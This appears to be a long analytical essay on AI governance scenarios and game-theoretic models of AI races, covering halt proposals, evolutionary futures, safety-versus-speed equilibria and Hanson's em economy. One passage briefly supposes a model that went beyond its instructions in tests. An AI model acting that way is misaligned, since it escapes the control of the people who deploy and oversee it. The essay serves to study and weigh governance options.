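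*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. It calls them both "trajectories" and "strategies", which blurs the difference between what will happen and what somebody should do. The table below lists the paper's risk ratings and adds a column for who could start each scenario.

| | Who could start it | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
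|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt**: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | The major powers, jointly | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project**: Washington races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide | One government | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch**: companies carry on with little interference | Nobody needs to, since it resembles the present | High | High | Medium | Medium |
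| **Threat of Sabotage**: rivals hold AI back by threatening to wreck each other's projects | States that can see and damage a rival's project | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, the Off Switch does best or ties for best on every risk. But no single government can simply choose among the four scenarios. The US government could announce a national project next month, but the announcement wouldn't secure its lead, prevent theft of its models or avert a war, and it can't order a worldwide halt.

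Barnett and Scher handle this better than the table suggests, because they ask whether each arrangement would last. They doubt that governments would leave companies alone once AI affected the balance of military power. They argue that mutual threats of sabotage work only while each side can see what the other is building and damage it in time. They also expect real events to mix the four arrangements.

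Barnett and Scher's near-term proposal answers the objection rather well. They accept that the political will for a halt doesn't exist, so they ask governments to preserve the option by building the monitoring, laws and institutions a halt would need. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build these together, because doing so commits nobody to using them. Together they would then be able to choose a halt, but could leave that decision for later. A government that expects to be winning in five years might refuse even that, since the Off Switch would then be a way to stop it. Barnett and Scher admit that authoritarians could abuse the Off Switch, and hope that careful design and enforcement by several countries would limit the danger.

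### How farming spread

Guive Assadi makes the most general version of the argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise the main powers would have accepted beforehand counts as chosen, even if it is nobody's favourite. So does competition set up on purpose, as when a country lets shops compete for customers.

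Assadi's historical example is farming, which produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering. Farmers could therefore support larger populations, and they tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

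The evidence for this account is limited, because nobody recorded what Stone Age people wanted and Assadi infers it largely from how badly farmers fared. He offers competition as a plausible reading of the research, not an established fact. Some bands may have welcomed a reliable harvest. Still, the explanation requires few assumptions, since the groups that farmed would have ended up with most of the land even if most people preferred to hunt.

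He also describes possible future cases, such as digital minds that competition reshapes into ever better workers.

### What could prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle keep competition from settling the matter.

A world government could ban practices that people don't want but that give their users an advantage. No state has ruled the whole world. A world government could form gradually, as national elites grow more alike and hand over powers, or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world's output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar jump from today's American or Chinese share could take one country to 95 per cent. The obvious drawback of a world government is that it could become a tyranny, with no outside world to compare it with.

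Strong coordination could do the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, each moved along by one every day so that everyone got a turn at the best places, and they enforced the rules themselves.

States have a harder time reaching agreements, partly because they keep secrets and can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and consider dividing the disputed territory in that proportion. The weaker country still has reason to refuse, because the stronger one could use its new territory to demand more. Better technology might help. For example, the two sides could jointly build a machine to enforce a treaty, but both would have to trust it. A programming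 contest in 2015 asked entrants to hide sabotage in the code of software for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program could make a tiny amount of nuclear material pass for a warhead, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

With a strong defensive advantage, people could ignore their competitors without losing control of their own future. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents but couldn't reach some remote islands. Some people in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, still live by hunting and gathering. For most of history, the sea protected them from farmers, so they didn't need a treaty.

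### A lower bound, worked through

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability can't be lower than the probability that they all fail. Assadi writes this as

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He recommends no particular numbers. Here are four possibilities:

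| Chance that world government, coordination and defence each succeed, given that the earlier ones failed | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% |
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% |
| 50%, 20%, 20% | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% |

Assadi scales the result down to account for any chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. A 20 per cent chance of that would reduce 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent.

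Assadi concludes that a person needs very confident beliefs to dismiss an evolutionary future. But the 80 per cent row shows that three estimates well short of near-certainty can together make such a future look remote, as far as the bound goes. These estimates are demanding because each has a condition attached. The last is an 80 per cent chance that defence will save us in a world where states have already failed both to unite and to cooperate. They may have failed because attack was easy and inspection was hard, in which case defence would probably be weak too. Someone who estimates the three chances separately and multiplies them will miss this link, and the bottom row shows how much it matters.

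### Are the three failures enough?

The formula assumes that an evolutionary future follows once all three conditions have failed. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else anyone could prevent such a future, but he doesn't prove that nobody could. If an evolutionary future follows those failures with probability *s*, the bound is multiplied by *s*, so 12.5 per cent becomes 7.5 per cent when *s* is 60 per cent. There are several reasons to put *s* below 100 per cent.

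Competition sometimes produces results that people want. If rival firms make medicines cheaper every decade, few people would have voted against that outcome. Assadi says that today's world contains many good things, although evolutionary processes largely produced it. Unguided competition therefore doesn't necessarily meet his definition, which requires a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

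Partial protections may also work together. For example, a treaty might delay a dangerous technology by three years, while a defence against it takes two years to build. Neither is strong by itself, but together they might be enough. Assadi's flowchart has a yes-or-no question for each protection, so both would count as failures.

A disadvantage also has to be large enough, and last long enough, for competitors to eliminate whoever accepts it. Assadi notes that technology has recently changed so fast that rivals rarely have time to weed out customs and institutions that don't suit the current stage. He worries that if progress slows, one set of practices could win and stay in place indefinitely. By his account, people might therefore have considerable freedom for as long as technology keeps changing, even if all three conditions fail.

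The political scientist Allan Dafoe, on whose work Assadi draws, argues that technology can seem to drive itself because competition for wealth and military strength constrains how technology and society can develop together. He calls this explanation military–economic adaptationism. How much choice an observer sees depends above all on the scale of the analysis. Someone who studies one ministry over five years will find officials who disagreed and could easily have decided differently, while someone who compares many states over three centuries may find that those that refused a decisive weapon no longer exist. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a scenario writer who says that people can or can't choose should specify the period and the competitors they face.

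The bound is a lower bound because it leaves out evolutionary futures that arrive even though one of the conditions is met. For example, a world government can collapse after a few centuries, or never use its power to stop the competition.

### Technologies that people held back

The most direct reply to the objection that competition always wins is that people do turn down useful technologies. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Countries with very different governments have similar rules on human cloning. States also agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

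However, a country that went ahead with nuclear power, human cloning or CFCs while others held back wouldn't have gained much power over them. A country that forgoes nuclear power can burn gas, and banning cloned babies doesn't make a country more likely to lose a war. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in fridges and spray cans at a bearable cost. Attempts to ban technologies that bring military power have a worse record. Hanson remarks in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that few military technologies have been successfully banned. He thinks a weapon can be banned only if it is both unusually harmful and unusually easy to police, and he isn't convinced that military robots qualify.

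So the useful comparison for AI is how much a country would gain by cheating and how soon the others would notice. If AI can automate its own improvement, the gain could be far larger than for any of the three civilian examples, but large AI projects are hard to hide. In notes to a podcast episode, Rodriguez and Cox describe "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal for a verified agreement between the countries that control major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and a secret project on smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. The first hardware for these checks would cost less than $10 billion.

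These figures come from people who want the plan to happen, and a general who has to open his data centre to a rival may object to an inspection scheme even if it looks cheap on paper. The same people seem to know this, since they put the chance of such a deal at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo adds that even with a deal, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent. Together, these estimates imply about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the plan is adopted and catastrophe avoided.

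### Lists as an agenda for bargaining

A second defence of these lists is that nobody needs to be able to choose a future alone. Voters can tell a government what to aim for, and negotiators can look for an outcome they all prefer to the one they are heading towards. The café owners need their table for this purpose, because without it they might not notice that both would earn more if both stayed closed.

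They then have to change the payoffs. Each owner gains £200 by opening, whatever the other does. Suppose each deposits money with a solicitor and loses £300 of it every Sunday she opens. If B stays closed, A now earns £900 by opening and £1,000 by staying closed. If B opens, A earns £500 by opening and £600 by staying closed. Staying closed is now the best reply in both cases, so the outcome that neither owner could choose before, both shops staying closed, is the only equilibrium. Assadi mentions a similar proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues, in which countries that sign an environmental treaty would deposit large sums and forfeit them if they break it.

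The café owners have two advantages over states. Each can see across the street whether the other is open, and both trust the solicitor to keep the money. A list of futures becomes useful to negotiators when it covers who would gain by breaking the agreement, how the others would find out, and what the offender would lose. Tegmark's list leaves these details out, but Barnett and Scher turn many of them into research questions, such as how governments could monitor the computers they know about.

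Kokotajlo has moved in the same direction. AI 2027 had denied recommending anything, but Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he and his co-authors openly recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Under the proposal, AI companies would reveal everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of a normative scenario, provided that the scenario also states how likely it is, as Plan A does.

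### A pledge to pause, dropped in 2026

Anthropic's change of policy shows how competition can weaken a commitment. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. For a single company this is easy to defend, since a pause that hands the lead to someone less careful might make everyone less safe. But if two companies are level and both follow the rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both think their safeguards are inadequate and would gladly stop if the other did.

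If a company did hold something back, its motives would be hard to judge. Suppose it shelved a finished model that had gone beyond its instructions in tests. This would show that competition had not forced a launch, but it would be only weak evidence that the company had acted against its own interest. Such a model could harm customers and bring in regulators, so shelving it might simply be the best commercial choice. The company could also cancel the launch without stopping its research.

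Anthropic's new rule gives little reason to hope that one company will choose the future. It doesn't rule out an agreement, because a company that won't stop alone might still stop together with its rivals. A clearer test would be whether a company or government that had signed a verified limit on development stayed in when it saw a chance to get ahead by leaving.

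## Modelling a technology race as a game

A company that has signed a limit on AI development will compare what it gains by keeping to the limit with what it gains by breaking it, and so will its rivals. The café owners could make that comparison with a table of four profits. The calculation for a technology race is slightly longer, because nobody knows who will win and haste can cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

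An analyst starts by listing the actors and the actions open to each. She writes down what each actor knows when it decides, since an actor that can't see its rival's move has to guess it instead of responding to it. She then works out the payoffs for every combination of actions, finds each actor's best replies and uses them to find the equilibria. Last, she changes one assumption and repeats the calculation. If a small change overturns the result, the result gives little support to a scenario.

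### Two developers who can wait or hurry

Developers A and B both want to build a powerful new technology. Each chooses whether to wait for safety tests or hurry, without knowing the other's choice. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both wait, there is no disaster and each is equally likely to win. If only one hurries, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and otherwise the one that hurried wins 80 per cent of the time. If both hurry, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses L.

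A developer that hurries alone therefore expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, minus 0.2L for the risk of disaster. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A 16 − 0.2L, B 64 − 0.2L |
| **A hurries** | A 64 − 0.2L, B 16 − 0.2L | A 35 − 0.3L, B 35 − 0.3L |

If B waits, A does better by hurrying when 64 − 0.2L is more than 50, which means L is below 70. If B hurries, A does better by hurrying when 35 − 0.3L is more than 16 − 0.2L, which means L is below 190. B faces the same choice, so the game has three ranges:

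| Cost of a disaster to each developer | Best reply | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Hurry, whatever the other does | Both hurry |
| Between 70 and 190 | Do what the other does | Both wait, or both hurry |
| Above 190 | Wait, whatever the other does | Both wait |

Suppose a scenario team has written one story about a careful decade and another about a sprint. If L is 100, both stories are plausible, because either pattern could last once it had begun. If L is 50, the careful decade ends as soon as one developer acts in its own interest, so the team would have to explain what stops developers from doing that. If L is 250, the team would instead have to explain why developers sprint, perhaps because someone misjudges the danger.

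In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. When L is 100, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 60 per cent likely to wait. When L is 150, 20 per cent is enough. A rumour about a secret project could therefore make the developers switch from waiting to hurrying when L is 100 but have no effect when L is 150.

The middle range also includes races that everyone would rather avoid. If L is 150 and both developers hurry, each expects −10, which is worse than if nobody had thought of the technology. But a developer that stops alone expects −14, so neither stops. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds something similar in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

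### Changing one number at a time

The thresholds of 70 and 190 come from invented figures, so it matters how far they move when one of those figures changes:

| Change to the game | Hurrying is always best | Waiting is always best |
|---|---|---|
| None | L below 70 | L above 190 |
| A lone hurrier wins 60 per cent of the time instead of 80 | Never | L above 30 |
| The loser gets 40 instead of nothing | L below 2 | L above 74 |
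| A second hurrier adds no risk, so the chance of disaster stays at 20 per cent | L below 70 | Never |

If the loser also gets a share of the benefits, there are almost no conditions under which hurrying is always best. A scenario writer who assumes that the winner takes everything has therefore already decided much of what happens in the scenario.

The last row matters when reading published models. If B is hurrying and A can't add to the danger by joining in, A gains no safety by waiting, so hurrying is A's best reply however terrible the disaster would be. Sufficiently great danger can therefore end the race by itself only if a second reckless developer adds to the danger.

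### How safe can a leader afford to be?

Real developers can be more or less careful, and one is often ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

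A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its project would succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. So the second team holds back as long as

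*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place, so it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes no risks.

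Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
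| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race with more teams is usually more dangerous, partly because the top two are likely to be closer together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. In their model, when more firms divide the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety.

Surprisingly, giving teams more information about capabilities tends to raise the risk. Teams that know they are nearly level will cut almost all their precautions, while teams that know nothing see only a small average benefit from doing so. Adding teams also tends to raise the risk, but both patterns have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. With the same enmity but a maximum capability of 6, going from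 two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent if teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

These results about information may not hold for real inspections, because the teams in the model choose their safety levels only once. They can use what they learn to judge how close the race is, but they can't reward a rival for slowing down.

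### What RAND's researchers assumed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), applies the same kind of reasoning to the United States and China. In its basic game, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. They have the same beliefs about benefits and dangers, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

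The first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, their chances of being first are even. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c*.

A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, accelerating is the best reply to either choice by the rival, although both countries would be better off if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than *c*, the race is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both countries stay at the baseline pace and one in which both accelerate. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 24.

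Whatever the value of *c*, the baseline pace is never the best response to an accelerating rival, because the full cost falls on both countries as soon as one of them accelerates. The last row of the table of variations shows the same case. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one and that this would change the game. The change would matter a good deal, because under their assumption mutual acceleration is an equilibrium at every level of danger.

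They also let the race run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect an interim return on their investment. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, both staying at the baseline is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*) < C − F,

where C is the interim return when both stay at the baseline and F is the return from accelerating alone. Put *c* at 10 in the example, so that the second bracket is 14. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the baseline must earn about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone does. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 14 more. Restraint thus becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer. The condition is also demanding because a company that rushes out a better product usually expects to earn more in the meantime. When countries can see each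 other's choices and punish acceleration by accelerating themselves, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, it is enough that mutual caution pays better than mutual acceleration.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. But they don't estimate A, B, *c* or *x*, so their algebra can't establish that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. It does support the more modest claim that, in either of their games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. A way to check on the rival would then matter even if both governments already feared the technology.

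### Wooden horses and chess champions

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) criticises the common inference that, because companies and countries are hurrying, hurrying must be in their interest. Grace asks readers to imagine champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make it a chess tournament, and any of them who wants a prize is making a mistake.

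In her other image, several cities drag wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities want one is a poor reason for a city to put the biggest in its own town square.

The distinction matters in practice, she points out, because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both uses depend on hurrying being the best selfish move, and many people hurrying doesn't establish that it is. In the two-developer game, an observer who sees both sides hurry can't work out L. If L is 50, each is acting in its own interest whatever the other does. If it is 100, each is hurrying only because it expects the other to. If it is 250, both are badly mistaken. A scenario writer would need a different turning point for each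 case: a change in the payoffs, a credible reassurance, or better evidence of the danger.

People who invest billions have probably thought about their interests, and their choices are some evidence about commercial returns, on which companies get regular feedback. Those choices are much weaker evidence about catastrophes that nobody has experienced. Tan (2025) offers another explanation for the hurry in *The Suicide Region*. He notes that standard theory predicts delay when investors face extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are accelerating, and he models their race as one in which each fears that the other will move first. Grace's argument reopens the question of whether going fast is a mistake but doesn't settle it, so somebody still has to estimate the payoffs.

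*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, models the race to build superintelligence as a game between two sides. If neither builds it, neither gains or loses anything. A side that builds it and keeps control gains W at the other's expense. If the builder loses control, which happens with probability *q*, both sides lose D. When the rival has stopped, building therefore has an expected value of (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, which is negative if *q* is greater than W/(W + D). If the rival stops, a side that thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good should also stop at any risk above 10 per cent. If it thinks losing control is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

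The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. By this formula, a threshold of 50 per cent means that a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. Ash also worried about how terrible losing would be. That doesn't change the threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped has nobody to lose to, but it does mean the country must be more confident that its rival has stopped.

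Much therefore depends on the value of winning. A commenter on the post questioned the assumption that D must be far larger than W, because an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that few government decision-makers think about life extension, though heads of AI companies might.

People's stated preferences can narrow the possibilities a little. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. Taken literally, their answers suggest that waiting is their best reply to waiting, as it is when L is above 70. The answers are also compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, because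 a person can support a pause that binds everyone and still be tempted to continue when the others stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A game of simultaneous moves leaves this out, because A's choice can't affect B's. Suppose instead that B sees what A does and usually copies it. If L is 50, A gets 50 when both wait, 54 when it hurries alone, 6 when it waits alone and 20 when both hurry. For any fixed choice by B, A gets more by hurrying. But if B copies A at least 62 per cent of the time, A does better on average by waiting.

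### Leaders that pause and rivals that watch

In the symmetric game, the two developers end up making the same choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country starts ahead. Each country either pauses or races, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Losing control harms both countries, and the harm can be larger than the value of winning safely.

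The table below applies their formulas to a race in which the winner gets the whole prize and capability largely decides who wins. Each number is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries follow the same policy.

| Equilibrium | The countries are level | One is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
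| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | No such range |
| The leader pauses and the other races | No such range | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A country far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing, whereas the one behind has little chance of winning unless it skips precautions. So a scenario in which one country pauses and the other carries on is coherent if the one that pauses has a large lead. If the two are level, the writer needs another explanation for the pause, such as an election or a mistake.

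Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, because people see losing control as more harmful than they used to. Most of their evidence comes from open letters, polls and summits in 2023 and 2024, which don't show how a government would weigh that harm against military advantage. Their 15 per cent figure is also a judgement, loosely based on surveys that asked researchers somewhat different questions.

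A race also lasts for years, and competitors can change speed along the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms might race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk, keeping pace is the only equilibrium. These are the same three ranges as in the two-developer game, although here the firms care only about profit and no government intervenes.

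Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they develop at full speed, and that safety research advances half as fast, so slowing to its pace would give growth of 5 per cent. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the firms are better off if they both slow down once that risk exceeds 5 per cent a year. For this restraint to last, neither firm can be willing to pull ahead alone, which depends partly on how the other would respond. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

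Visibility therefore helps here, whereas it usually made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The two results are compatible because firms here can respond to what they see, so one can show restraint when its rival does. In the Armstrong model, each team makes only one decision, so it can only learn that its rival is close behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. In the model, three competing AI companies take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. Without such a rule, even making every company devote a quarter of its computing power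 to safety, up from 5 per cent, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent.

Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then adjusted the strength of the contest for the prize until racing companies chose that speed. His game therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to take 18 months, but not why they would take that long. In the game, no strength of contest leads companies to choose a takeoff shorter than about 13 months.

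Gan's comparisons between policies are more useful than his dates, though they rest on the same inputs. If one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the race slows much less than it would under a rule for all of them. If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, but Gan accepts that real companies publish late and keep some research private. He also applies the model to the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model the race goes on as fast as before.

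The list of actions can matter as much as the payoffs. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) allows the United States and China to sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in the one-shot game both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, whereas it could support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries. A model that gives countries only two options, fast and slow, cannot produce Root's result because it leaves out sabotage.

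### When the player isn't a single person

All these games treat a country or a company as a single player with one set of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies. In practice, a president, a defence ministry and the head of an AI company may each want something different, and whichever of them prevails determines the country's move. Roussel and colleagues call these contests within a country nested games. Their example is the American presidential election, held every four years, which can lead the ruling party to favour short-term results over the nation's long-term interest.

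Suppose that in the two-developer game the country's loss from a disaster, L, is 200, so waiting is best for it whatever the rival does. Its leader expects to have left office before most of the damage arrives and counts only 30 per cent of it. Her L is therefore 60, which makes hurrying best for her whatever the rival does. The game still predicts her behaviour correctly if the analyst uses her payoffs, but they are harder to find out than the national interest, and they change when someone else takes over.

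Sincere disagreement can have a similar effect. If A puts the loss from a disaster at 60 and B puts it at 200, A hurries and B waits. This isn't an equilibrium for any value of L that both accept. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. Mistakes about the rival matter too. When L is 100, a false intelligence report that lowers A's confidence that B will wait from 80 per cent to 50 is enough to make A hurry.

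A rival might also be reckless. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies rational firms that would each stop if the other did, but that suspect the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost certainly stop. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can do harm at moderate trust, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

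Laboratory experiments suggest that people also respond to things the payoffs don't capture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe development always earned more in the current round but raised the chance that the player would lose everything at the end. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. The data didn't support the researchers' expectations that the level of risk and players' own attitudes to risk would make a difference.

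The experiment's failure to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none, and each player risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Language models can't easily replace the human players either. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models that played the same game followed more extreme policies than people had. Still, the finding about falling behind is useful to a scenario writer, because in most of these games being behind matters only through its effect on the odds. A government that learns its rival is six months ahead may abandon its safety tests within a week, even if the odds and the harm a disaster would do still favour waiting.

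## Deriving futures from markets and selection

A race between two governments can be written as a table with four outcomes. If a thousand firms each choose between hiring people and using machines, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, and no firm could work out its best reply to all the others. Economists avoid this problem by assuming that each firm is too small to affect the going wage or price, so it only has to respond to it. The analyst then looks for the wage or price at which nobody gains by changing what they do. Selection also simplifies the analysis, because if some kinds of actor grow or multiply while others shrink, an analyst can work out which kinds will become common without knowing what any of them intends.

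### Copying a worker until it no longer pays

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) uses this sort of reasoning to describe a whole society. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, with that person's skills and habits. Hanson assumes that people can make ems cheaply, copy them and run them at different speeds, but don't understand brains well enough to redesign them. In line with his preference for simple baselines, he also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He then applies standard results from economics, physics and other sciences to many parts of em life.

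He begins with supply and demand. Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run, and a certain job pays $40 an hour when a million workers do it. Suppose also that the wage halves whenever the number of workers doubles. These figures are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Workers | Hourly wage | Hourly profit from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $40 | $38 |
| 2 million | $20 | $18 |
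| 5 million | $8 | $6 |
| 10 million | $4 | $2 |
| 20 million | $2 | $0 |

At a wage of $40 an hour, anyone who can copy a suitable em makes a profit of $38 an hour by doing so. Each new copy slightly lowers every other worker's wage, but most of that loss falls on people other than the one who made the copy. Copying therefore continues until there are 20 million workers and the wage is $2. A human who needs $10 an hour to live on can no longer earn a living from the job.

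The result depends on competition between owners. In this example employers always pay $40 million an hour in total, so someone who owned every worker would make no copies, because they would raise her costs but not her revenue. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson therefore included in the wage the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for a type of job. He also included the cost of training an em, divided by the number of trained copies. If training costs $1 million and each copy works 10,000 hours, training adds $100 an hour to the wage of a single em, but only 10 cents an hour to the wage of each of a thousand copies.

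Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He thinks this will happen by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In the example, that means a wage of at most about $8.

### What a limit on copying would do

Now suppose the law allows only 5 million workers in this job. The wage stays at $8 an hour, and each copy earns $6 an hour more than it costs to run. Who gets the $6 depends on the law. If ems keep their wages, they earn four times what they need. If the government auctions permits to the ems' owners, the owners will bid up to $6 an hour for a permit, and the ems may be no better off than they were without the limit.

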